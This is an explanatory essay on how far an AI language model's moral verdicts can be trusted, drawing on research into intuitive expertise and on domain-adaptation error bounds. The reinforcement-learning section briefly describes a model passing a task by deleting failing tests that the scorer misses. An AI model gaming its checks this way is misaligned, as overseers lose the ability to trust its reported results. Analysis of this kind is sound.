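# Which moral situations AI systems were corrected on, and when their verdicts can be trusted

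## When learned intuitions can be trusted, and how language models learn

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of writing to produce text and, increasingly, to carry out work on a computer. The best known are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models face moral questions either when people ask for their opinion, often about a case from philosophy, or when something morally awkward comes up during a task they've been given.

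The trolley problem is the most discussed of the philosophers' cases. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a switch that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think the bystander may pull the switch. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people think it is wrong to push him, even though one person dies and five live in this case too.

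A current model will give a fluent answer about either case. Suppose a company asks the same model to reconcile a year of invoices, with access to the firm's files and email and nobody watching. The model finds payments for safety tests that the emails suggest never took place. It can finish the job and keep quiet, raise the matter with the employee who assigned the work, refuse to go on, or write to a regulator. A verdict is what a model says should be done, or does, in a particular case, so the answer about the trolley and the choice about the payments are both verdicts. A verdict reflects a moral disposition, which is the model's stable tendency to judge or act in a certain way in morally loaded situations.

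Unless we already know the right answer, we have to judge how much weight either verdict deserves by looking at where the disposition behind it came from. Psychologists who study human expertise have worked out how to do this for people.

### What makes an expert's intuition reliable

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuitive judgment went wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders and other practitioners whose quick decisions mostly went right. They expected to disagree on many points but agreed on most. Both accept the account of intuition as recognition given by Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, in which a cue in the situation brings stored information to mind and that information supplies the answer.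 On this account, a nurse who senses that a baby is gravely ill is doing the same kind of thing as a child who recognizes a dog.

For a person's learned intuitions to be trustworthy, the environment has to contain valid cues, meaning stable relations between what the person can observe and what happens next. The person also needs enough opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

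Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. In research that Kahneman and Klein describe, some of these nurses could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not say how. Interviewers asked them about particular incidents and identified a set of cues. Some of these had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A study at a different hospital confirmed the findings. The cues exist, nurses see many sick infants, and a test soon confirms or refutes a hunch.

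Traders who pick individual stocks lack reliable cues. If public information could predict how well a share will do, the price would already reflect it. There is therefore next to nothing for a trader to learn, even over thirty years of practice with results every evening.

Practice can also teach false intuitions. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments "wicked" when their feedback does this. Kahneman and Klein repeat his example of an early twentieth-century physician who believed he could sense which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he gave them the disease he had predicted, and each new case strengthened his belief in his ability.

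Professionals with real skill in some parts of their work may lack it in others. Auditors may be expert with hard data such as accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. Professionals often don't notice when they move beyond the tasks they are skilled at, because an unskilled answer comes to mind just as readily as a skilled one.

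Confidence in an intuition is not a reliable sign that it is accurate. While serving in a psychological research unit of the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and left each interview convinced that he could predict how the candidate would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had negligible validity, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. People feel sure when the information they have is consistent, even if it is poor. Kahneman and Klein advise judging the accuracy of an intuition, one's own or someone else's, by looking at the environment and the person's history of learning that environment.

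Their paper synthesizes earlier work and reports no new experiment, and the trades it covers are not all judged by the same measure of success. Researchers who study fire commanders usually identify the experts by their standing among colleagues. Researchers in Kahneman's tradition compare the expert with the best available statistical formula, which is a harder test, since an experienced clinician can fail it and still do better than any novice. Whether an intuition counts as reliable therefore depends on the measure used.

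Butterfill's lecture notes *Cognitive Miracles* quote a shorter version of this advice from Hogarth. A person should trust an intuition when past experience was representative of the present case and came with plenty of valid feedback, and should otherwise be careful. This advice rests on the feedback condition, the claim that an intuition is reliable only if its owner learned it from representative cases with accurate feedback.

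### The moral version

Joshua Greene, in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), applies the same thought to ethics. Greene, a philosopher turned neuroscientist, separates automatic emotional responses from slow, conscious reasoning, and likens the two to a camera's automatic settings and its manual mode. Automatic responses work well, he argues, only where trial and error has shaped them. The trials may lie in the lives of distant ancestors, whose genes leave people quick to fear snakes. They may lie in the history of a culture, which is why people whom no gun has ever harmed are afraid of guns. Or they may belong to one person's life, as when a child touches a hot stove. Greene knows of no other way for an automatic response to acquire the information it needs. It would be a "cognitive miracle", in his phrase, if people had reliably good instincts about moral problems for which genes,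 culture and personal experience had all left them unprepared, and for such problems he recommends conscious reasoning. (Michael Dale, who quotes the passage on snakes, guns and stoves in *Neurons and normativity* (2020), objects that the idea of an unfamiliar problem is too unclear to use.)

Greene's *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (2017) breaks the condition into two requirements. A learner needs "good data", meaning a sufficiently representative set of cases, and a "good trainer", meaning a source of feedback aligned with the values of whoever will finally evaluate the results.

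He illustrates this with fishing. Somebody who learned to fish in the Caribbean may be ready for the Mediterranean but not for ice fishing in Manitoba. So whether a set of practice cases is representative depends on the cases in which somebody will later rely on the intuition. But even a learner who has met every fish in the target waters can come home with the wrong catch, because the instructor has to know which fish are worth catching, and this depends on the purpose. Some fishers want fish that taste good, others want fish that sell, and a sport fisher may want fish that put up a fight.

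Misleading feedback can also come from the environment rather than a person. Greene imagines a rat whose favourite food contains a slow poison that the rat cannot detect. Every meal is rewarding, so the feedback is immediate and consistent, but it leads the rat to keep eating the food that kills it.

In nursing, a blood test can settle whether an infant had an infection, but ethics has no comparable test for whether the bystander may pull the switch. The idea of a good trainer fills this gap. Kahneman and Klein could rely on outcomes, whereas Greene relies on feedback that agrees with the evaluator's values. A moral intuition is therefore reliable relative to somebody's values, and two groups who disagree about ethics can judge the same upbringing differently.

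Greene uses these tools to explain why the footbridge case misleads people. They recoil from pushing the man because they have learned, from their own lives and the lives of others, that deliberate violence tends to end badly. But the case stipulates that this time violence brings about the best possible result. The fault is in the data, because people learned their reaction from situations unlike the one they are asked to judge. In public controversies such as abortion and capital punishment, the bigger problem is bad training. People learn from their own side, which rewards its own opinions, so even a competent learner ends up with the group's prejudices.

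Greene then argues for consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. This requires the further premise that the aversion to pushing the man off the bridge is only a stand-in for an estimate of consequences. A philosopher who thinks the man has a right not to be used to stop the trolley will reject that premise. The feedback condition does not depend on which moral theory is true, since it concerns only how a response came about.

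### Railton's more hopeful view

Peter Railton, in *The affective dog and its rational tale* (2014), thinks that writers such as Greene have underestimated moral intuition. They treat an emotional intuition roughly as an automatic reaction to a particular stimulus. Railton instead cites a growing body of neuroscience in which the affective system, the part of the mind that produces feelings, is a flexible learner that keeps revising how it values the available options.

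Railton's main example, as Greene retells it, is a defence lawyer in a murder trial who has overwhelming evidence but senses that she is losing the jury. She feels a persistent urge to drop her detached, meticulous manner, so she speaks from conviction and wins the case. She could not have said at the outset what she was responding to, but long experience with people and courtrooms had prepared her. Railton also defends the usual reaction to a story by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, in which an adult brother and sister decide to have sex once, with contraception, and come to no harm. People condemn the pair but struggle to say why. Railton answers that the siblings put their relationship at risk and were lucky that it survived, so the condemnation may reflect a real danger that people sensed but could not put into words.

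Greene grants much of this. He once suggested that the horror at pushing someone off a bridge comes from an inborn response specific to personal violence, but he now thinks that learning plays the dominant part. He agrees that learned intuitions can be smart, and he thinks they serve people reasonably well in everyday group life, where the problems concern lying, stealing and broken promises, and everyone has had years of practice with other people's reactions. He also quotes with approval Railton's caveat that if a person's experience was impoverished, unrepresentative or biased, the resulting responses will be too. Both therefore accept that the reliability of an intuition depends on the feedback that shaped it. They differ over emphasis, largely because they want moral thinking to do different things. Greene wants it to settle disputes, in which intuitions conflict and at least half of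 them must be wrong.

His strongest reply to Railton is a changed version of the trial, in which the prosecutor has the better feel for the jury, plays on its racial prejudice, and sends an innocent man to prison. Both lawyers learned from whether juries were persuaded, so what they learned was how to persuade juries. The persuasive lawyer in Railton's version also has justice on her side, but her training did not ensure that. A later paper in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect*, similarly argues that even if sophisticated learning produced philosophers' moral intuitions, philosophers still need to give readers a reason to trust the ones they rely on.

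Greene describes intuition using a concept from computer science, "model-free" learning, which attaches a value directly to an action because it brought rewards in the past, without a model of what leads to what. A rat that has learned in this way to press a lever for food will, under some conditions, keep pressing when it is full. Greene argues that such a learner, however sophisticated, cannot make up for unrepresentative cases or for rewards that reinforce the wrong behavior. Slow deliberation may not solve the problem either, because someone who carefully weighs bad intuitions alongside good ones may only reach a compromise between them.

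### How a language model is made

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers called weights, often many billions of them. Given a stretch of text, the network computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To write, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers train the model by adjusting its weights in several stages. Each stage uses a corrective signal, which changes the model because its output was worse than another by some standard, but the comparison differs from stage to stage.

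**Pretraining** comes first and uses by far the most text. The model receives a passage from a web page, a book or a piece of code and has to predict each token from the ones before it. The comparison is between the model's forecast and the token that the author in fact wrote. The usual measure of error, or loss, is

loss = −log p(the token that actually came next)

When the training text is "She returned the wallet to its owner," a model that gives "owner" a probability of 0.2 has a loss of about 1.6 at that word. At a probability of 0.8, the loss is about 0.2. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. The standard is whatever somebody wrote, and the same formula applies to a judge's opinion, a novelist's speech for a murderer and an anonymous comment. A text that defends pushing the man off the bridge makes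 the model more likely to produce similar defences, just as a text that condemns it makes similar condemnations more likely. A model's pretraining prior is the behaviour it would show after this stage alone.

**Fine-tuning on demonstrations** trains a model that continues text to answer questions. A freshly pretrained model may well respond to a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore collect prompts with good answers, written by people or other models, and continue training on them. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, but it now compares the model's prediction with the next token in the demonstration. If the demonstration for a trolley question gives the arguments on both sides and then cautiously favors one, the model becomes more likely to write that kind of answer. But the demonstrator supplied only one answer,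 so the training doesn't show which other answers would have been nearly as good and which would have been dreadful.

**Preference training** fills in some of that. The model now writes the answers itself, two or more to the same prompt, and a judge picks the better one. The comparison is between one of the model's answers and another. The judge may be a person, or a second model working from written principles. Since people cannot read millions of answers, developers commonly use the judges' choices to train a preference model, which gives every answer a score r. A standard formula links the scores to the choices:

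P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the probability that a judge prefers either one is 50 per cent, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the preference model until its probabilities fit the judges' choices. The language model then writes new answers, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely, usually with a penalty for changing the language model too much from what it was before this stage. Some developers skip the preference model and train the language model directly on the judged pairs.

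The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so if a user asks what to do about faked safety tests and both of the model's answers are poor, training still moves the model towards the less poor one. The judge also compares only the text of the answers, with no report of what happened when someone followed the advice. Which moral questions appear among the prompts depends on the developer's choice of data, which outsiders can see only in part.

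**Reinforcement learning on tasks** replaces the judge's opinion with a result that a program can often check. The task may be a mathematics problem with a known solution or a software bug for which tests exist. It may also be agentic, meaning that the model acts through tools over several steps instead of only answering. In one widely used method, the model attempts the same task several times, a scorer gives each attempt a reward, and each reward is compared with the group's average. Suppose the model tries eight times to repair a program and two repairs pass the tests. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the average is 0.25. The two successful attempts score 0.75 above the average, so training makes every action in them more likely. The six failures score 0.25 below it and become less likely. If all eight pass, every difference is zero and this comparison doesn't change the weights.

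Training therefore does not separately correct conduct that the scorer does not detect. If the model passes by deleting the failing tests and the scorer misses this, the model becomes more likely to delete tests. If the model finds incriminating emails during the repair and reports them in one attempt but ignores them in another, both attempts earn the same reward if they pass the tests.

Developers vary the order of these stages, mix them and repeat them. Once a version is in use, however, its weights normally stay fixed from one user to the next. A nurse who misses an infection finds out within days and learns from the mistake, but a model's poor verdict changes nothing unless the developer collects the exchange and trains a later version on it.

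## The feedback condition restated for a trained model

Greene requires a learner to have good data and a good trainer. For a language model, this gives three questions to ask when deciding how far to trust a verdict: which cases went into training, whether the new case resembles them, and whether the trainer was good. The first two are both about data, but it helps to separate them because a developer can look up the answer to the first, while people may argue for a long time over the second.

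For a trained model, the feedback condition has three parts. The first is coverage, the range of situations on which the model received a corrective signal. The second is signal accuracy, which is how well the standard used in training matches the standard used to judge the verdict. The third is whether the new case is close enough to the corrected ones.

Suppose the model that comes across payments for safety tests that never took place had been trained on ten thousand questions from employees who suspected fraud at work, and the judges had preferred answers that told the employees to keep records and see a lawyer. The training would cover advice about fraud well, but nobody would have corrected the model on what to do when it finds such files itself. The firm's lawyers might accept the judges' standard, while a safety regulator might find it timid. Somebody would also still have to show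 that advising a person who has found fraud is enough like finding it.

### How far training resembles culture and experience

Greene was writing about people and rats, but two of his three sources of trial and error have natural counterparts in a model. Pretraining corresponds to culture. A model trained on a million warnings about guns has no direct experience of them, like many people who fear guns. Reinforcement learning corresponds to personal experience. When a model attempts a task eight times and gets a score for each attempt, its learning is closer to that of a child who touches a hot stove.

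People keep teaching their children to fear guns partly because guns keep killing people, and a community that taught the opposite would suffer for it. Pretraining provides no such feedback, because the model is trained in the same way to predict a coroner's report and a film script in which shooting solves everything. The corpus contains what people learned from their mistakes, but the training doesn't mark which pages contain it. The model will learn that coroners and scriptwriters write differently, because that helps prediction, but it gets no signal about which of them to follow.

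The comparison with personal experience fails for a different reason. The pain of a hot stove comes from the same event that does the damage, so the child is unlikely to learn the wrong lesson. If a model wipes a simulated customer's records during training, nobody loses anything, and the reward falls only if a separate scorer notices. Preference training relies on judges, so it is even less like touching a stove and more like learning manners.

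Trained models have no good counterpart to genes, since training normally starts from random weights. Developers drop versions that behave badly and build on the better ones, which is a kind of selection, but it involves a handful of versions rather than thousands of generations.

One could also question whether a model's verdicts are intuitions, since current models often write out long reasoning before they answer. Greene discusses a similar complication in people, whose quick judgments may sometimes rest on an unconscious model of how things work. He gives grammar as an example. A new sentence structure would still sound wrong to everyone even if it became desirable overnight, whereas a driver who hears that an event has moved takes another road. A rich internal model therefore doesn't guarantee flexibility. A language model's written reasoning also comes from the same weights as its quick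 answers, and the same rewards shaped both. Reasoning may well improve a verdict, but we can also ask whether training corrected the reasoning on cases of this kind.

### A ceiling on the error in new cases

Computer scientists have studied the same problem in simpler learners. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the example of a spam filter. A company trains the filter on the email of its current users and then hands it to a new user, whose mail looks different. How often will the filter go wrong? Their answer is a bound, meaning a figure that the error rate cannot exceed:

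error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + ½d + λ

The error is the share of cases on which the learner's rule gives the wrong answer. The bound applies when there are two possible answers, such as spam and not spam, or acceptable and unacceptable.

The symbol d stands for the divergence between the training cases and the new ones. It depends on how often two rules that the learner could have adopted give different answers in each set. One rule might be to tell the employee who assigned the work about anything irregular, and another might be to tell that employee unless he is involved. If these rules disagree in 4 per cent of the training cases and 34 per cent of the new ones, the gap between the two rates is 0.30. The divergence is twice the largest such gap for any pair of rules. Cases where two rules agree give the learner no reason to prefer either, so a large d means that training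 left open a choice that will matter in the new cases.

Ben-David and colleagues adopt this measure after trying a cruder one that counts every statistical difference between the two sets, even differences that would not affect any available rule. The cruder measure overstates the danger, and nobody can estimate it accurately from a limited sample.

The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates that any single rule open to the learner can achieve on the two sets. If the best rule errs on 1 per cent of the training cases and 2 per cent of the new ones, λ is 0.03. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) describes λ as a measure of how far the two settings conflict, and notes that it is zero when the same rule gives the right answers in both and the learner can adopt that rule. It is large when cases that look the same call for different answers. Greene's rat, for example, learns to turn right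 out of a red room because the cheese is there, and then somebody moves the cheese. For a model, the alarming emails in every training exercise might be irrelevant props, so the model should carry on, while at a real firm the same emails are evidence of a crime. If nothing in the text distinguishes the two situations, no rule can be right about both.

The proof uses only the triangle inequality. If a case has two possible answers and two rules disagree about it, any third rule must disagree with at least one of them. The learner's rule is h, and the best joint rule is h*.

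1. The error of h on new cases is at most the error of h* there plus the rate at which h and h* disagree there.
2. That rate of disagreement is at most the rate on the training cases plus ½d, by the definition of d.
3. The rate on the training cases is at most the error of h there plus the error of h* there.

Adding these up, the two errors of h* make λ, and the bound follows.

So far the training answers count as correct. Moral judges make mistakes, and the same inequality shows what the mistakes can cost. Wherever the model is wrong about a training case, either it disagrees with the trainer or the trainer is wrong. The error on training cases is therefore at most the model's disagreement with the trainer plus the trainer's own error rate:

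error on new cases ≤ disagreement with trainer + trainer's error + ½d + λ

(One could leave the trainer's mistakes inside λ, since Ben-David and colleagues allow the two settings to have different answers. Keeping them apart shows how much better judges could achieve.)

Here is an example in which every figure is invented. A model contradicts its trainers on 2 per cent of the training cases, and the trainers are wrong on 5 per cent. Half the divergence is 0.30 and λ is 0.03:

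0.02 + 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.03 = 0.40

The model agrees with its judges on 98 in 100 training cases, but the guarantee for new cases is only that it will get at most 40 in 100 wrong. More training on the same cases could lower that limit by at most 2 in 100, and perfect judges could lower it by another 5 in 100.

An average may also fail to show which kinds of cases the trainers got wrong. Suppose 5 per cent of the training cases concern whistleblowing, the trainers got all of those wrong and everything else right, and the model learned to agree with them perfectly. If the new cases are all about whistleblowing, the model will be wrong every time. The bound is consistent with this. The model's rule and the correct rule disagree on 5 per cent of the training cases and on all of the new ones, so half the divergence is at least 0.95, and the bound is at least 0 + 0.05 + 0.95 + 0 = 1.

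A developer can lower the ceiling by correcting the model on some cases of the new kind. Ben-David and colleagues consider a learner that minimizes a weighted average of its errors, with weight α on the new cases and 1 − α on the old. This average differs from the error on new cases by at most (1 − α) × (½d + λ). In the invented example, giving the new cases half the weight reduces the contribution of distance and conflict from 0.33 to 0.165. But a small number of new cases gives a noisier estimate of the error.

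The inequality only sets an upper limit on the error, so a total of 0.40 is compatible with a true error of 1 per cent. A model may handle a kind of case perfectly even if its training included no examples of it. Missing feedback therefore removes a reason to trust the verdict but isn't evidence that the verdict is false. Greene makes a stronger claim, that intuitions will be unreliable if either good data or good training is lacking. Showing that they are unreliable requires some evidence about the new cases themselves, such as his argument that the footbridge case reverses the usual link between violence and bad results.

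The bound also concerns an error rate over many cases, so it doesn't give the chance that a particular verdict is wrong unless that case is a random draw from the set. Nobody can simply compute the bound for a large language model. When Ben-David and colleagues estimate d from samples, they must add an allowance for sampling error, which grows with the variety of rules the learner could adopt. If their measure of this variety were one billion (again an invented figure) and somebody had a million examples of each kind, the allowance would be about 680, but an error rate can't exceed 1. The bound is useful here as a list of the ways a well-trained model can still go wrong.

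### Can anybody tell which cases are new?

The question of closeness assumes a difference between new cases and old ones, but Dale says no one has made this difference clear. He is criticizing Greene's advice to distrust automatic responses to unfamiliar problems. Greene's example of an unfamiliar problem is driving a car for the first time, but a learner driver already has an evolved ability to follow moving objects and years of experience as a passenger, and perhaps with toy cars. If a problem had to be new in every part to count as unfamiliar, none would qualify, but if one new feature were enough, nearly every problem would, since hardly any decision recurs in the same circumstances.

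Dale considers a compromise under which a problem is unfamiliar when it combines familiar parts in a new way, just as a new car can be made entirely of known materials. This fits the trolley cases, but somebody still has to decide how much novelty is enough, and he finds no convincing place to draw the line. Familiarity also varies from person to person. Climate change may be familiar to a daughter of climate scientists who has thought all her life about the long-term survival of the earth, but unfamiliar to a friend who has barely considered it. People also cannot easily measure how familiar a problem is to them.

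The differences between people are less of a problem with a model, because all copies of a released model share one training history. Much of that history is in the developer's files, so someone with access can count the questions about climate change, read the answers that judges preferred, and see how often the judges disagreed.

Dale also counts anyone who has read or talked about an issue as somewhat familiar with it. But a person can discuss climate policy for thirty years without learning whether any of their opinions were right. The feedback condition is narrower than familiarity because it requires correction. A model's training files let us separate the two by counting the documents on a subject and, separately, the times a judge compared answers about it.

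The lack of a clear line between familiar and unfamiliar situations matters less once closeness is a quantity. Half the divergence can take any value from 0 to 1, and trust can fall gradually as it rises. Dale could rightly reply that a firm still needs a cut-off somewhere, because it either lets the model act alone or doesn't. But that cut-off depends on how much error the firm can tolerate in that task, not on the meaning of "unfamiliar".

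Butterfill's objection in *Cognitive Miracles* is harder to meet. Our quick judgments about moving objects seem to work easily for cartoons, even though humans did not evolve among them. These judgments rest on general principles that are false as physics but apply to drawn shapes as well as to stones. Whether a problem is unfamiliar therefore depends on how the process behind the judgment works, and Butterfill thinks we don't know much about that process for moral judgment.

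A companion lecture, *Which Moral Scenarios Are Unfamiliar?*, adds that quick judgment in other domains has characteristic errors that expertise doesn't remove. An ordinary-looking moral case might trigger such an error even in an expert. But the footbridge case may be less strange than it looks, because most people have experience of betrayal and of being used. To show that it is familiar, one would have to identify its important components, then show that each is familiar and that combining them creates nothing unfamiliar.

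Reading a model's training data cannot settle whether a case is of an old kind for that model. Suppose the data contain ten thousand exercises in which the model found something irregular and told the employee in charge, and the judges approved each time. If that employee was innocent in every exercise, the data fit two rules equally well: tell the employee in charge, or tell somebody in authority who isn't involved. A fraud committed by the employee in charge is an old kind of case only if the model learned the second rule. If it learned the first, its training gives no protection there.

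Ben-David and colleagues define divergence relative to the rules that the learner can adopt, so their mathematics has the same dependence. Their bound uses the worst pair of rules, so it can be applied without knowing which rule the learner has. This can work for a simple spam filter, but a large network can adopt far more rules. If its inputs contain any reliable difference between training exercises and a real firm's mailbox, one available rule agrees with the correct rule on every exercise and disagrees with it on every case at the firm. Half the divergence is then 1, and the bound allows any error rate at the firm.

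Butterfill's objection therefore succeeds against anyone who has only the training data. Someone who also has the model can change one detail of a case, such as who committed the fraud, run both versions many times and see which rule fits the results. Psychologists can rarely do this with a person, because people remember the previous version.

*Cognitive Miracles* suggests two ways to judge a process without knowing how it works. One is Hogarth's rule about representative experience and valid feedback, the source of the three questions. The other is Greene's proposal to treat disagreement between well-informed people as a sign that they are facing an unfamiliar problem. Dale rejects this proposal because people also disagree about familiar problems.

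Dale is right that disagreement is a poor measure of novelty, but it does limit how accurate the signal can be. If two judges give opposite answers on 20 per cent of cases, their error rates must add up to at least 20 per cent, by the triangle inequality again, so their average error rate is at least 10 per cent. We can work this out without knowing the right answers, provided each case has only one.

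The same calculation works for one judge on two occasions. Sackris and Dale (2024), in *Some Socratic Modesty*, report an experiment in which Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong gave people the same moral dilemmas a week apart. Depending on the dilemma, between 8 and 20 per cent of people crossed the midpoint of the scale, with an average of 14 per cent. If each dilemma has one right answer, participants like these are wrong at least 7 per cent of the time on average, which is more than the 5 per cent assumed for the trainers above. Trained judges comparing two answers about an invoice may be steadier than these volunteers, who were answering sacrificial dilemmas. But steadiness and agreement are much weaker evidence of accuracy than inconsistency and disagreement are of error, because judges who share a prejudice will agree with each other every week.

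### Right by whose standard?

Calling a trainer's label wrong requires a standard, and philosophers disagree about whether ethics has one. Greene judges a trainer by the values of "the ultimate evaluators, whoever we happen to be". A moral realist, who thinks some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, will judge the trainer by those truths.

An imagined slave-owning society illustrates the difference. It trains a model to help return people who have escaped, and the model does exactly what its owners want in every kind of case they care about, so its dispositions are reliable by their values. A realist who thinks slavery is wrong will answer that the owners are mistaken, however well the model performs. Greene has no sympathy with the owners, but his definition of good training doesn't exclude theirs.

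In return, people can apply his standard. A hospital that wants to know whether a model's trainers shared its values can judge a sample of the training cases itself and count how often it disagrees with the trainers. It can estimate λ the same way. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), λ usually can't be quantified without at least some labelled cases from the new setting. Recording the staff's first reactions isn't enough, because those may also come from unrepresentative experience. Greene compares a person in this position to an angler who goes sport fishing for the first time and plans from an explicit goal instead of old habits. Working out what your values imply for an unfamiliar case is slow, and you can get it wrong.

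"We" also has to refer to particular people. Suppose the evaluators are a whole public that divides 60 to 40 on every case. Even the best rule then contradicts 40 per cent of them on the training cases and 40 per cent on the new ones, so λ is 0.8 even without any other source of error. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* points out that such bounds are practical only where each case has a definite answer.

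Realists have the opposite difficulty, because their standard is the same for everyone but they need some way to find out what it requires. Sackris and Dale argue that nobody can certify a moral verdict as correct without already knowing which features of the case matter, and that we often don't know this. They apply the argument to the bystander at the switch, which many people regard as the easy trolley case. John Taurek asked in 1977 why a bystander may sacrifice the man on the side track for five strangers, when the man would do no wrong by refusing to sacrifice himself if he controlled the switch. Judith Thomson, who had long thought that the bystander may turn the trolley, changed her mind for a similar reason. In an experiment by Ezio Di Nucci, people first considered a version in which they could also sacrifice themselves. More than 60 per cent then refused to divert the trolley in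 the standard case, which reversed the usual result.

Sackris and Dale don't claim that the refusers are right. A trainer who marks "the bystander may pull the switch" as correct may also be right, but the answer isn't shown to be right by being popular or obvious. In a note to his earlier paper on unfamiliarity, Dale points out that Greene never says in detail what it means for a way of judging to be reliable. It might mean that the process tends to produce true beliefs about the world, which leaves open whether it also tracks moral truth.

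Butterfill compares moral judgment with judgments about physics and about grammar, and how bad this problem is depends on which it resembles more. Physics can show that people's quick judgments about falling and thrown objects are systematically wrong. On standard views, a theory of a language could not show the same about its speakers' quick judgments of grammar. If ethics resembles physics, a model that has learned what people think may have learned their errors. If it resembles grammar, people's judgments would not be systematically wrong in this way, and the main task is to collect them properly. Even then, Butterfill would not rely on a few experts, since linguists have come to think that their own judgments about sentences need checking by careful experiment.

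This dispute affects only part of the bound. One can measure how often a model contradicts its trainers without knowing whether the trainers are right, and the divergence depends only on the cases and the available rules. These two terms account for 0.32 of the 0.40 in the invented example. The other 0.08 comes from the trainers' error and λ, which depend on the standard and can grow a great deal when it changes. A vegetarian who thinks the trainers were wrong about every question involving meat should assign them a higher error than someone who agrees with them would, and may reasonably trust the same model less.

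Some failures count against a model on either view. If it approves a payment but condemns the same payment when the request contains a typing error, one verdict is wrong by any standard that gives the case a single answer. We can find such pairs without a moral theory, but to show that a consistent model is also correct, we need a standard of what is right that the person relying on the verdict is willing to defend.

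## Famous dilemmas in pretraining text

People often test a language model's ethics by asking about a famous dilemma, meaning a case that published texts discuss at length, such as the trolley problem. Pretraining probably corrects a model on such cases many times, but only on what people write about them, which limits how far its verdicts can be trusted.

### How often the dilemmas occur

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often the trolley problem or any other famous dilemma occurs in pretraining text. Outsiders could not make such a count for most leading models, because the developers keep the text private. Some corpora are open, however, and tools exist for searching them. Infini-gram counts how often an exact string of words appears in a corpus. OLMoTrace finds stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data.

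Searching for several phrases would give a better count of trolley problems in pretraining text than searching for "trolley problem" alone. The single phrase would pick up articles that use it in passing and miss retellings that never name the problem or that swap the trolley for a train. Readers would then take a random sample of the matching documents and record whether each one sets out the case, which verdict it gives, if any, and whether it is a copy of another page.

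Two searches together also give a rough estimate of the total number of documents, including those both miss. Suppose a search for one phrase finds 4,000 documents that set out the case, a search for another finds 3,000, and 1,500 are on both lists (these figures are invented). The second search found 37.5 per cent of the first list. If it found the same share of all such documents, there are 3,000 / 0.375 = 8,000 of them. The true number is probably higher, because a document that uses one stock phrase is more likely to use the other. The documents' verdicts would be more useful to know than the total, since a model would learn something different from 8,000 documents that all favour pulling the switch than from 8,000 that are evenly split.

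Researchers can test what a model has memorized without access to its training text. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the first 40 per cent of each of thirty riddles from the web and asked them to continue it word for word. The models reproduced up to 43 per cent of the riddles almost exactly, which they could hardly have done unless those riddles were in their training text.

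The same test would work on a well-known passage about the footbridge dilemma. If a model passed, that would show the passage was in its training text, though not how often it appeared. Failure would show very little, because a model can learn a much-paraphrased story without memorizing any one version of it.

### What predicting the text corrects

Take all the training passages that set out the switch case and are about to give a verdict. Suppose that 70 per cent of them go on to approve of pulling the switch and 30 per cent to disapprove. If the model gives approval a probability of q, its average loss at that point is

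loss = −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

The loss is lowest where 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.7. The average loss there is about 0.61, compared with about 1.39 for a model that approves with probability 0.99. Training therefore pushes the model towards the split among the writers, even if one of the verdicts is true.

The model also learns which verdict goes with which kind of text. An essay that has just praised Kant will probably end differently from one that has just added up the lives saved. A freshly pretrained model's verdict on the switch therefore depends on the words that come before the question.

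The passages do not show whether a choice turned out to be right, and for the trolley problem they could not. The problem fixes the results of each choice in advance, so no later event could reveal whether the bystander acted rightly. A story about a lost wallet, by contrast, may include later events, such as the owner weeping with relief or the finder losing his job for keeping the money.

### Verdicts from people who had no feedback

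This suggests an argument against trusting a model's verdict on the switch. The verdict comes from what people wrote, and hardly any of them have had to divert a runaway vehicle. Their reactions to the case come from other situations, and nothing has corrected them on this one. Copying those reactions adds no feedback, so the model's verdict will contain whatever errors theirs did.

One reply is that a model that had learned the majority view could be far more reliable than any of the people it learned from. If each of 101 writers independently has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if each has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority will be right about 2 per cent of the time. The writers are also far from independent, since many of them learned of the case from the same few philosophers. Greene disputes that their reactions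 to the footbridge case do better than chance, and counting documents cannot settle whether they do.

The text also contains arguments, and I think this limits the objection more seriously. We can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises without asking whether the author ever had feedback. Thomson changed her mind about the bystander because of an argument, and a model that reproduces that argument gives the reader something to examine. But the objection still partly applies, because the premises of such arguments often rest on a reaction to another imaginary case. Her argument depends on the thought that the bystander need not sacrifice himself.

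A third reply is that culture can pass on real experience to people who never had it, as it does with the fear of guns. This is true when someone has faced the choice, seen the result, and written down both. Many moral situations meet this condition. *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022) collects more than 100,000 everyday cases and the discussion around them from an online forum, and sorts the cases into 47 topics. These cases are messier than the trolley problem, which was designed to be stark, and their stakes are smaller.

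Someone who describes a quarrel over a loan to a brother has usually seen at least some of the consequences. The strangers who comment haven't seen them and mostly never hear how the quarrel ended, but they do learn whether other readers agree with them. A model trained on such pages can learn from the real experience in the stories, but the verdicts in the comments may reflect little more than what that forum approves of.

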